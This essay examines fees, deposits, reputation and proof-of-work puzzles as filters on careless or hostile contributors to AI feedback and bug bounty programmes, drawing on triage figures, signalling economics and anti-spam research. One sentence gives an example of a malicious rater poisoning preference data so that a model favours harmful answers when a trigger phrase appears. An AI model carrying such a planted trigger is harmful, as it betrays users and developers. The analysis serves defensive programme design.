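# Small participation costs as a filter on low-effort and adversarial feedback contributors

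## Who contributes feedback, and why bad contributions are expensive

A participation cost is the money, computing time, effort or standing that a contributor must give up to submit something. Organisations that take submissions from the public sometimes impose one as a filter, hoping it will deter careless or hostile people but not those with something useful to send. Such filters are relevant to developers of AI systems, who rely on outsiders for much of what they know about how their models behave. Alignment, the work of making a model do what people want, uses at least three kinds of data that a developer can collect from a crowd.

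Contributors judge a model's answers through ratings, where they score one answer, or preference comparisons, where they pick the better of two. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys what can go wrong with it, starting with the people who give the feedback.

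Red-team transcripts record deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A contributor tries to get the model to produce something it should refuse, and the developer keeps the conversation as training material or a test for the next version.

Flaw reports come from people who find a problem and tell the developer, often for money. A standing offer to pay for such reports is called a bug bounty, a practice AI developers adopted from software security. Many companies run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programmes accepting reports on AI systems had doubled in two years and that valid reports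 of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%.

Most of the figures below come from software security, which has years of counts of how many submitted flaw reports were worthless. These counts exist because a reviewer can usually run the software to check whether a reported flaw is there, whereas no test can show whether one answer is really better than another.

### What contributors want

The careful expert wants a reward, a reputation or simply a fix, and checks a finding before sending it. Sprague thinks such people are still better than AI tools at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can cheat even though its code has no faults. In rating work, the careful expert reads both answers to the end.

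Sincere but mistaken contributors believe they are helping, and they can be quite skilled. AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*, a second-hand summary and so a weak source, lists both first-time bug hunters and experienced researchers misled by AI agents among the people who submit bad reports. Raters make honest mistakes too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries for errors missed over half of the critical ones, even with no time limit.

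A low-effort contributor submits feedback without checking it and risks little by doing so, often to earn more rather than to do harm. Developers frequently pay raters per example, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a rater who skims earns more per hour than one who reads. Some raters hand the job to a chatbot, so the developer doesn't get the human judgment it asked for.

Speculative contributors submit many unlikely claims in the hope that someone will pay for one of them. This can take real work. AI Directory describes people who build systems that automate the whole process, from scanning software for flaws to submitting the reports. Unlike contributors who are merely lazy, these people consider their chances of being paid and would presumably stop if those chances got low enough.

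The last type of contributor is the attacker, who submits feedback to change the system or the data and gains from that change, whether or not the submission is paid. For example, a malicious rater might try to poison the training data by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears.

Reviewers have a hard time telling these contributors apart. A reviewer sees only a report and perhaps an account name, and a confident report of a nonexistent flaw reads much the same whether the sender is sincere or has already tried dozens of times that day. A participation cost is appealing because it acts on the sender before any reviewer has to judge the report.

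### Minutes to write, hours to refute

Reviewers use "triage" to mean checking incoming submissions and deciding which are valid. Casey Ellis, who helped to build Bugcrowd, argues that AI has made reports almost effortless to write and send, but disproving one takes as much work as before. Ellis (2026) explains in *Needle problem?* that obvious junk is quick to close, while a plausible report takes a skilled person an hour to rule out.

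Reviewers spend the hour because investigating a false report wastes only that hour, while dismissing a true one leaves the flaw in place and may discourage the researcher from reporting again. Bugcrowd and other platforms therefore designed their queues to avoid ever missing a real flaw, and gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. This worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare, and Ellis still thinks the principle is right.

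The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet with perhaps thirty billion installations. In *Death by a thousand slops*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), described how much time vulnerability reports took his seven-person security team. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. By July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing twenty reports for each genuine one.

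The top of that range assumes that every report took four people three hours, which Stenberg does not claim. With three people at an hour each the figure is 60 hours, which is still a lot for a project whose reviewers are partly volunteers. Some of them, he wrote, might have three hours a week for curl altogether, and eight bad reports had arrived in the previous week alone. (The project stopped paying for reports early in 2026.)

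Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", meaning fluent machine-written text that nobody has checked. If 5% were valid, about three quarters were neither valid nor recognisably machine-written. He suspected AI in many of those as well, but a filter that caught only recognisable slop would have let most of the invalid submissions through.

Invalid reports come in several kinds, and some are nobody's fault. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels HackerOne's reviewers use: "informative" for a true observation that needs no security fix, "not applicable" for a claim with no reproducible problem, "duplicate" for a flaw already reported by someone else, and "spam". Wordfence (2025), a company that protects WordPress websites, published the contents of its queue for November 2025. Of 746 reports, 158 (about one in five) were in scope,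 307 were out of scope, 166 were rejected and 115 were duplicates.

That proportion seems fairly normal. The security firm Sophos has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions, or 19%, since it opened its public programme in December 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. At the software company Elastic, analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable, and Elastic (2026) says this was already true before language models arrived.

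AI can help refute bad reports. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to sort public HackerOne reports into valid and invalid, and it caught only about 28% of the invalid ones because it tended to accept whatever looked like a vulnerability. Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI agents now process close to half of all reports there, at least as accurately as human analysts. According to Anthropic's marketing page *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, validation time fell from 20 minutes per report to 5. But the agents handle clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates, which already took little effort to check, while reports that need judgement still go to people.

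### The volume in 2026

HackerOne says AI began driving up the number of reports in February 2026. Its third quarter was the busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter, and October was just below September's peak. Lee gives growth rates but no totals. He also says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving. HackerOne sells triage, so it has an interest in making that claim, but other people's figures also suggest an improvement.

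Microsoft's figures are the most striking. Ellis cites a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the company's queue, in which Miller said that submissions had grown tenfold, to around 10,000 a month, while the share in which engineers found nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. That still leaves about 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix. At an hour each, the minimum Miller gave, they take up about fifteen engineers full-time. A tenth of the volume at the 42% peak rate would have produced 420 such reports a month.

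The same thing happened to curl, to a greater degree. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 the share of reports the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled. Since that share was three times the earlier rate, the team was receiving roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. Each one takes more work than a false alarm, because after verifying the claim somebody has to judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug got in and publish an advisory. A month later, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on this work and worrying about his colleagues' health.

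Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says that most of the reports are now correct, that the list has had to bring in more maintainers, and that two people using similar tools now find the same bug every day.

Quality has not improved everywhere. Computing reports that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and that most of the new ones were false or poor. Elastic found that its own ratio got worse in the first half of the year. The load increased everywhere, including where quality improved.

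### Confirmed rate, yield and reviewer hours

A programme can impose four kinds of participation cost on contributors. A fee is a payment that the contributor does not get back, even if the submission is valuable. A deposit, or stake, is money that the programme returns if it accepts the submission or judges it to be in good faith, and otherwise keeps. With a track record, a run of rejected reports lowers the contributor's score or cuts off their access. Required work is effort or computing time that the contributor must put in before submitting, for example to produce a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of the reported flaw.

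Judging whether any of these helps requires three numbers: the confirmed rate (the share of submissions that reviewers find valid), the yield (the number of valid submissions received), and the hours that reviewers spend. The figures in this table are invented and assume that every report takes four hours to review.

| Programme | Reports | Valid (yield) | Confirmed rate | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
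| Free entry | 200 | 20 | 10% | 800 |
| Small deposit | 60 | 18 | 30% | 240 |
| High fee | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40 |
| Free entry, contributors with better AI tools | 600 | 150 | 25% | 2,400 |

The high fee produces by far the highest confirmed rate and the fewest hours per valid report, 5 compared with 40 for free entry. But it also stops people from reporting twelve of the twenty flaws they would otherwise have reported.

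Comparing the hours saved with the valid reports lost at each step is more useful than comparing confirmed rates, which can't show whether a step is worthwhile. Moving from free entry to the deposit saves 560 hours and loses two valid reports, or 280 hours saved for each flaw missed. Moving from the deposit to the high fee saves another 200 hours but loses ten more valid reports, or only 20 hours saved for each flaw missed. A programme willing to spend 100 hours to learn of a flaw should therefore require the deposit but not the high fee.

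The bottom row roughly resembles the Microsoft and curl cases. The confirmed rate is two and a half times that of ordinary free entry, but reviewers have three times the work. If they have only 800 hours, they will read a third of the reports and find about 50 valid ones, more than before, but will leave about another 100 valid reports unread.

All of this depends on what reviewers count as valid. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says about 43% of the year's vulnerability reports turned out to be "just a bug", meaning a real defect with no bearing on security. These reports lower the confirmed rate, but the project still wants them. A participation cost that drove away their senders would therefore improve the confirmed rate while leaving curl with more bugs.

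Yield is also the hardest of the three to observe once a filter is in place, because reports that were never sent can't be counted. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme in October 2026, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. This is the strictest filter a programme can apply, and it reduces both the reviewer hours spent on new reports of this kind and their yield to zero.

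## How a cost changes who takes part

Most programmes want fewer bad reports without refusing all reports, which is what Google did. A participation cost leaves the choice to contributors, who usually know more about their submissions than a reviewer who has yet to read them. Each person can compare what a submission may bring in with what it costs, and will submit if

pB + w − e − F − (1 − p)D > 0

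B is the reward for a valid submission, and p, the acceptance chance, is the contributor's own estimate of the probability that reviewers will judge the submission valid. The other benefit, w, is whatever the contributor gains even from a rejected submission, such as the satisfaction of trying to help. The effort, e, is the value of the time and computing spent on the submission. F is the fee and D is the deposit.

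This assumes that people care only about the average outcome and that the programme keeps the deposit after every rejection, even of an honest mistake. B should include any credit that comes only with acceptance. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds the reputation a researcher gains from a valid report to the bounty in this way.

Solving for p gives the lowest acceptance chance at which submitting is still worthwhile:

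- with a fee, p = (F + e − w) / B
- with a deposit, p = (D + e − w) / (B + D)

Suppose the reward is $1,000, a report takes $2 of effort because an AI tool writes it, and w is zero. With no charge, anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of acceptance should submit. A $250 fee raises that threshold to 25.2%. A $250 deposit raises it only to about 20.2%, because successful contributors get the deposit back.

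Low thresholds attract speculative contributors. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen blames these contributors for much of the recent flood of reports. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare because thinking up an attack took far more work than checking it, but that they are now worth submitting. He suggests a deposit of about $100, which would raise the threshold to 9.3% for a $1,000 bounty but only to 1.01% for a $10,000 bounty, barely enough to deter someone whose report has a 1% chance of being right.

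### Why a fee can remove the wrong person

The threshold depends on effort, so it can differ widely between two people facing the same charge. For example, an expert might spend $600 worth of time on a report that has an 80% chance of acceptance, while a speculator might spend $2 worth on one that has a 30% chance.

| | Expert | Speculator |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance chance | 80% | 30% |
| Effort | $600 | $2 |
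| Expected gain with no charge | $200 | $298 |
| Expected gain with a $250 fee | −$50 | $48 |
| Expected gain with a $250 deposit | $150 | $123 |

The fee deters the expert but not the speculator. Changing its size doesn't help, because the expert gives up at $200 and the speculator gives up only when the fee exceeds $298. A fee filters people by their net gain, which is often smaller for those who do careful work.

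The speculator and the expert both still take part when the deposit is $250. A deposit above about $426 but below $1,000 would deter only the speculator, because he expects to lose 70% of any deposit and she expects to lose only 20%.

A deposit has the same effect as a fee combined with a higher reward. If the programme charged a $250 fee and raised the bounty to $1,250, both contributors would have the expected gains in the table's last row. So a programme that charges a fee can offset some of the harm to experts by paying more for valid reports.

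The timing of the expert's decision also matters. Once she has found the flaw, she can't recover her $600 of effort, and she would happily pay $250 for an 80% chance of $1,000. The fee deters her earlier, when she is deciding whether to start looking. Experts might therefore pay a newly introduced fee for a while before the programme's operators notice that they are bringing in fewer findings.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, identify the same weakness in a flat tax on messages. A sender pays the tax whenever his gain from the message exceeds his costs, regardless of its value to the reader. The tax therefore blocks some messages that the reader would have valued and lets through harmful ones that are profitable enough to send.

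### When nobody is paid

People often give feedback on AI systems without pay, for instance by marking an answer as good or bad. B is then zero, and the condition for taking part under a fee becomes w − e − F > 0. This condition doesn't include the chance of acceptance, so the fee selects only on how much people want to submit, net of their effort.

Suppose a mildly helpful user gets $1 of satisfaction from reporting a bad answer and spends 10 cents' worth of effort doing it, while someone else would gain $50 by getting the developer to change the model. A $2 fee would deter the first person and have almost no effect on the second. The second person might be a devoted volunteer, someone with a grievance or an attacker, and the fee affects all three the same way.

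With a deposit, contributors still have to consider their chance of acceptance. If the deposit is $2, the helpful user submits if she thinks she has more than a 55% chance of getting it back, but the person with $50 to gain submits even if he is certain to lose his deposit. The programme also needs some way of deciding which opinions to accept.

### The sorting condition

Economists first studied this problem in hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot observe ability might infer it from education. In his example, workers in one group each produce 1 and workers in another each produce 2, regardless of their education. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

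Less productive workers will skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and more productive workers will get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the groups apart perfectly. But if education cost everyone y, the requirement would have to be above 1 to deter the less productive workers and below 1 to attract the more productive ones, which is impossible. Spence concludes that a signal can distinguish people only if it costs the more capable ones less. He counts time and unpleasantness as costs, as well as money.

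Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered how a government can direct benefits to people who need them when it can't observe who they are. One method is an "ordeal", a burden that helps nobody but that people must bear to qualify. They mention tedious administrative procedures, and Eyal and Herlitz give long waits and travel as examples from healthcare. An ordeal can sort people even when it burdens them equally, because they gain different amounts from the benefit. If one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10, an ordeal that takes 11 units from each will leave only the first applying.

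In all these examples, a participation cost sorts contributors if it takes a larger share of a bad contributor's expected gain than of a good one's. The shares can differ because the costs differ, as with Spence's workers, who all gain 1 from passing as productive, or because the gains differ, as with Nichols and Zeckhauser's applicants, who all face the same cost. The $250 fee doesn't meet the condition, because it takes 125% of the expert's $200 gain and only 84% of the speculator's $298. The deposit does, because the expected loss is 25% of the expert's gain and 59% of the speculator's.

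Spence notes that a signal may be informative about some jobs and useless for others, because its cost can depend on one ability and not on others. For example, a programme that requires a working attack makes reporting easier for people who are good at writing attacks, but may make it hard for someone who is better at spotting mistakes in a system's design.

A participation cost can also stop filtering contributors when technology changes. A clear, detailed report was once a fairly good sign that its writer understood the flaw, because writing one was harder without that understanding. Language models have made such reports easy to write with or without it. Zheng and colleagues expect reviewers to rely less on how a report reads and more on reproducing its evidence. Cohen mentions that answering a reviewer's follow-up question also used to be a real burden for the person who had sent the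 report, but no longer is.

Charging more than sorting requires is wasteful. In Spence's example, raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 does not affect the less productive workers but makes the more productive ones pay for extra schooling. A $900 deposit would deter the speculator no better than a $450 one, but it would reduce the expert's expected gain from $110 to $20.

### What a programme should charge

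A programme also has a threshold chance of acceptance below which a report isn't worth reading. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) describes the programme's interests using V, the value of a valid report, and C, the cost of processing any report. If the programme pays B for a valid report, checking a report with chance p of acceptance is worthwhile on average when p(V − B) > C, so the threshold is C / (V − B).

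If a report takes four hours to check at $75 an hour, C is $300. If a valid report is worth $4,000 to the programme and earns a $1,000 bounty, the programme should check any report with at least a 10% chance of being valid. It can then set a charge that makes submitting worthwhile for contributors at the same 10% threshold. For contributors who spend $2 on a report, that charge is a fee of $98 or a deposit of about $109.

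| Value of a valid report | Lowest chance worth checking | Matching fee | Matching deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 30% | $298 | $426 |
| $4,000 | 10% | $98 | $109 |
| $31,000 | 1% | $8 | $8 |

If the bounty stays the same, a programme should charge less the more it values a valid report. These charges suit only contributors who put in very little effort. Someone who has to put in $600 of effort won't start without a 60% chance of success, even when submitting is free, so any charge makes things worse in their case. The programme has to compromise because it can't see how much effort each contributor puts in.

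A simpler idea is to make contributors cover the cost of checking. Laszka and colleagues attribute this to a 2002 proposal by Schechter, and say that nobody uses it because it would stop many people from reporting. For the $4,000 report, a $300 fee would set the contributor's threshold at 30.2%, three times the programme's own. The fee is too high because the contributor receives only $1,000 of the report's $4,000 value.

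A programme that keeps the money may overcharge. Loder and colleagues analyse an "attention bond", a deposit that a sender puts down with each message and that the reader can choose to keep. In the simplest version of their model, the best deposit for senders and readers together is the reader's cost of reading minus the average value of a message to her. But a reader who sets the deposit for her own benefit will price as a monopolist would, based on how much senders can afford, and will lose some messages that were worth sending.

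Charges can also change what people submit. In Laszka and colleagues' model, hackers find possible flaws and decide how long to spend checking them. Without a penalty for invalid reports, they spend no time checking, because discarding a false finding earns them nothing. If one in five of a hacker's findings is real and each rejected report costs $50, checking a finding first saves $40 on average. The hacker will therefore check it if doing so takes less than $40 worth of time. A $50 fee on every report gives the same incentive, since discarding a false finding saves the fee.

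Laszka and colleagues compared three policies in a simulation with two kinds of hackers, one much better at checking their reports than the other. Charging for each invalid report, which is much like keeping a deposit, improved the programme's outcome by up to 52%. Requiring a minimum share of valid reports improved it by 31%, and limiting the number of reports by 13%. The charge did best because it let each hacker decide how much checking was worthwhile. When the hackers were equally good at checking, the charge did no better than the minimum share, with improvements of 69% and 70% respectively. The parameters are invented, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. None of the policies helped when bounties were too low, because the hackers had little reason to take part.

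Oyama and colleagues are less optimistic. In their model, researchers and criminals race to find the same serious flaws. Only the researchers bear the participation cost, because criminals can exploit flaws without submitting anything. In the main example, raising that cost by about a third reduces the number of experts from 26 to 9. Experts keep joining until the expected payoff only just covers the cost, so an increase drives many of them out. The programme saves on triage and bounties, but criminals find more of the flaws first.

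A participation cost benefits the programme only if triage is burdensome enough. Otherwise it is what Oyama and colleagues call a "false economy". The more damage a breach would do, the more burdensome triage must be for the programme to benefit. If the programme can freely adjust its bounty, then in their main example it never benefits from the participation cost, since it could have reduced the number of reports by paying less. The remaining experts each win more often, however, so a platform that looks at success per researcher would think the policy was working.

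As Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, this model contains no low-quality reports. Filtering out such reports is the main reason for having a participation cost, but here the cost can remove only experts. The model is therefore better evidence of how a filter can do harm than of whether filters do harm overall.

Their work provides a test of whether a participation cost has helped. It certainly has if the savings exceed the number of valid reports of severe flaws lost, multiplied by the cost of a breach, because criminals can at worst exploit every flaw that researchers no longer report. In the invented programme from the previous section, a small deposit saved 560 reviewer hours and lost two valid reports. At $75 an hour and $1,000 a bounty, it saved $44,000, so it was certainly worthwhile if a breach costs less than $22,000. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because criminals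 might never have found those two flaws.

### Paying once or paying every time

A programme can charge people when they join or each time they submit. Consider a speculator who sends 1,000 reports. Each costs him $2 and has a 0.5% chance of earning $1,000, so he expects to make $3 a report, or $3,000 altogether. A $250 joining fee would hardly matter to him, but it would stop an expert who has one report to send and expects to gain $200. A $5 fee per report would instead deter the speculator, turning his expected $3 gain into a $2 loss, while still leaving the expert with $195.

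A joining fee costs the least per submission for the people who submit most, and once they have paid it, it gives them no reason to submit less. There is some experimental evidence that charging for use has a stronger effect. In a 2003 study of email postage by Kraut and colleagues, cited by Loder and colleagues, it reduced communication more than a flat charge for access did. Postage also made senders more selective, but recipients didn't take it as a sign that a message was valuable.

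Joining costs are more useful for making punishments effective. A person who can open a new account for free loses little when a programme bans the old one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that cooperation can survive when new accounts are free if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. A joining fee can replace that treatment. If the programme closes an account after ten rejected reports, a $250 joining fee works out at $25 per rejection for anyone who keeps coming back. The fee then works rather like a deposit, though an honest newcomer still has to pay $250 upfront.

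### Unequal wealth

The same charge is a bigger sacrifice for a poor contributor than for a rich one. Suppose someone has found a possible flaw, and reporting it carries a 50% chance of winning $1,000 and a 50% chance of losing a $250 deposit. Reporting it would gain $375 on average. But economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Such a person would report the flaw only if they had more than about $333 in savings. Someone with $300 would not report it, even if their work was as good as a richer contributor's.

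Deposits also tie up money. A contributor with four reports awaiting review, each with a $250 deposit, needs $1,000 in cash, even if all of it is eventually returned. Oyama and colleagues add that deposits are a greater obstacle for researchers without conventional banking, and that identity checks shut out researchers in some countries entirely.

Asking for time instead of money puts a heavier burden on people who could earn more in that time. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that making welfare recipients do menial work for low wages deters those who secretly earn more elsewhere, while people with few alternatives lose little. In bug reporting, however, the people with well-paid alternatives are often the experts. An hour's work means giving up $150 for someone who could earn that much elsewhere, but only $10 for someone who could earn $10. The requirement therefore deters non-experts more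 than experts only if the experts are much faster, for instance if an expert needs one hour and a non-expert needs twenty.

### Contributors who misjudge their chances

All the thresholds above depend on what contributors believe about their chances. Sincere but mistaken people overestimate theirs. According to Cohen, these people used to send most of the false reports.

Such a person might believe a report has a 90% chance of acceptance when the true figure is 5%. With a $250 fee and $2 of effort, he expects to gain $648 on average but will actually lose $202 on average. A $250 deposit would deter him even less, because he thinks he has only a 10% chance of losing it and so counts it as a cost of $25. Deterring him would take a fee of about $900 or a deposit of almost $9,000. A deposit therefore does little to discourage people who are likely to be right or people who wrongly think they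 are.

Underconfident people make the opposite mistake. Suppose a newcomer believes her report has a 15% chance of success, but it really has a 70% chance. She would send it if that were free, but she won't risk a $250 deposit. A programme that introduced the deposit would lose her good report and still receive the overconfident person's bad one.

How often this happens depends on how closely confidence follows skill. The nearest evidence comes from Jo's *Hackers' self-selection in crowdsourced bug bounty programs* (2020), a study of 156 programmes on HackerOne between 2015 and 2019. Programmes that described their rewards and scope in detail attracted more participants than vaguer programmes did, but those participants had weaker records on average. Jo had expected this, reasoning that uncertainty about payment puts off people who doubt their chances and that experienced hackers tend to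 rate themselves more highly.

This suggests that confidence and skill go together to some extent. But Jo's data included only reports that programmes had accepted. Someone who was confident and always wrong would never have appeared in it, so the study can't show how many such people the vaguer programmes attracted.

Losing money may eventually teach overconfident contributors to lower their estimates, which would make a charge for each report more effective against people who submit regularly. The charge can't do much about overconfident first-time reporters, who learn only after making the mistake. Cohen's proposal to refund anyone who was at all earnest would spare them the loss, but reviewers would still have to read their reports.

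## Computing puzzles against spam

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed charging email senders in computing time instead of money. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want postage, because a note between friends shouldn't cost as much as a stamp. Instead, the sender's computer would have to do a few seconds of otherwise useless calculation before the recipient's mail program would accept the message. This is now called proof of work. (It has nothing to do with the proof of concept in a flaw report.)

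The calculation must take a moderate amount of work, and its answer must be quick to check. Computing many answers together must not save much work, so that a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much work as one. Dwork and Naor give the example of ten seconds to compute an answer and a hundredth of a second to check it. At that rate, a computer running all day could send 8,640 messages. The calculation depends on the message, the time and the destination, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for many recipients.

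Dwork and Naor also proposed two exemptions. Each user could keep a list of frequent correspondents, who could send them mail without doing the calculation, and approved bulk senders could pay a fee for a shortcut through the calculation.

### How Hashcash works

The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997 and described more fully in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. The output looks random, and nobody knows how to predict it without running the function.

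1. The sender's program writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and a random starting value.
2. It adds a number, called a nonce, and hashes the whole line.
3. If the hash begins with the required number of zero bits, the puzzle is solved. Otherwise the program changes the nonce and tries again.
4. The recipient's program hashes the finished line once and counts the zeros. It also checks the address and the time, and makes sure that nobody has used the same line before.

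A website can send a visitor a random challenge to put in the line. An email recipient has no chance to send one, so senders choose their own starting values. Back points out that an attacker could therefore spend a year solving puzzles dated for the same day and use them all at once.

Each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that the first k bits are all zero is 1 in 2^k, and the sender needs 2^k tries on average. For k = 20, that is 1,048,576 tries. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that a web browser manages about 500,000 hashes a second and an ordinary compiled program about 50 million. At those speeds, the browser would need about two seconds on average and the compiled program about a fiftieth of a second. By chance, about one puzzle in seven takes more than twice the average time.

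Each extra bit doubles the work, so it is easy to set an absurd difficulty. In a 2026 forum thread about the cryptocurrency Zcash, *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, one poster told a researcher that Zcash would only read vulnerability reports submitted with a solution to a 73-bit puzzle. Solving one takes about 9.4 × 10^21 hashes on average, or six million years at 50 million hashes a second. The post's template gave an expected running time of one week, which would require 1.6 × 10^16 hashes a second. The post may well have been a joke, since another member had just accused the researcher of being an AI bot, and the thread contains no evidence that Zcash ever had such a rule.

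### Why no single difficulty worked

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spam emails a day. Laurie and Clayton exempted mailing lists, which sent about 40% of the legitimate emails, because no list could solve a puzzle for every subscriber. The remaining legitimate emails came to about 60 a day for each computer on the internet.

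They then worked out what spammers could afford. A computer cost $500 and lasted about a thousand days, so with electricity and a connection it cost at most $1 a day to run. A spammer with 100 computers who wanted to make a profit of $100 a day needed each one to bring in $2 a day. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each computer had to send 40,000 emails a day. It could not send that many if each email required a puzzle that took just over two seconds.

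But the price spammers charge could rise. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and at that price they needed to send only 2,000 a day. About 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, so an advertiser would spend about $33 per sale. Many could afford that: a mortgage lead was worth $50, and some companies were selling fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. To stop these spammers, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

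Many spammers also used hijacked computers, which they didn't pay for. One virus, MyDoom, had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean three million machines worldwide. Owners would find it very hard to notice their machines solving puzzles in the background. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and aimed to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail. Each machine could then send only 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

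The last two rows of this table apply the same method to assumptions that Laurie and Clayton mention but don't work through.

| Assumption | Daily limit per machine | Time per puzzle | Limit compared with the average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers buy machines and charge 0.005 cents | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds | 667 times |
| Spammers buy machines and charge 0.1 cents | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 33 times |
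| A million hijacked machines, spam at 1% of legitimate mail | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 times |
| Three million hijacked machines, spam at 1% | 83 | 17 minutes | 1.4 times |
| A million hijacked machines, spam at 0.1% | 25 | 58 minutes | 0.4 times |

The 33 in the second row is too high, because spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they already had. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes a puzzle that depends on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. It ran only about four times slower on a TV set-top box than on a workstation. Even with such a puzzle, that fourfold difference reduces the 33 to about 8.

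Few people send an average amount of email, so even a limit of four or eight times the average would affect some ordinary users. Laurie and Clayton looked at a day's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider. They found that 93.5% had sent fewer than 60 messages, but 1.56% had sent more than 240 and would have been over the limit. An hourly limit would have affected more people, because many switched their machines on just before sending their mail, while spammers' machines run all day. A 346-second puzzle allows only about ten messages an hour, and 13% of users sent more than that in at least one hour. Even the looser limit, meant for spammers who buy their own machines, would have delayed 5% of users.

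No single puzzle difficulty could work, because a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers also stopped many ordinary senders. Laurie and Clayton thought that proof of work would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest people must do and what spammers can do. A puzzle filters senders well only if it burdens spammers more than honest people, and hijacking reverses this. An honest sender pays for the computer and waits for the answer, while a spammer uses someone else's computer and does neither.

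### Charging strangers more

Two years later, Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that the difficulty need not be the same for everyone. In their scheme, new senders face a puzzle that takes about 350 seconds. After 14 messages with no sign of spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds. Whenever a filter flags a message as spam, the sender's next 14 messages require the longer puzzle again. In a simulation with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

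The average of 52 seconds just misses Liu and Camp's target of 50 seconds or less for honest senders, which they took from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper. Shortening the punishment to ten messages lowers the average to about 42 seconds and hardly affects spammers.

The scheme still works when the filter misses a lot of spam. With slightly different puzzle difficulties, a filter that caught only 60% of spam still made spammers spend 348 seconds of computing time per message, because they rarely sent ten messages in a row without being caught. False alarms matter far more. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest messages instead of 1%, about half of an honest sender's mail would fall within 14 messages of a false alarm, and the average computing time would rise to about 184 seconds per message.

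Much of the benefit comes from the sender's reputation and would remain without the puzzle. If the reputation system were removed instead, everyone would face the 350-second puzzle, and Laurie and Clayton's objection would apply in full. Their average user received 80 spam emails and 45 legitimate ones a day. A filter that blocked 99% of the spam would let through fewer than one a day, equal to 1.8% of the volume of legitimate mail, which is already close to the 1% target.

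A puzzle does help when a mail server knows nothing about a sender. The server can accept the message, refuse it or require a puzzle, and the puzzle lets an honest newcomer in eventually. It also limits how much one machine can send to the whole internet, without anyone having to count the messages. But the newcomer's first 14 messages take 82 minutes of computing, and a reputation system that shares its records could count messages anyway.

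Liu and Camp found that the scheme still works if known senders have no puzzle and strangers face one that takes more than 400 seconds. This is close to Dwork and Naor's original list of frequent correspondents. The reputation system determines who has to solve a puzzle, and another burden could replace the puzzle.

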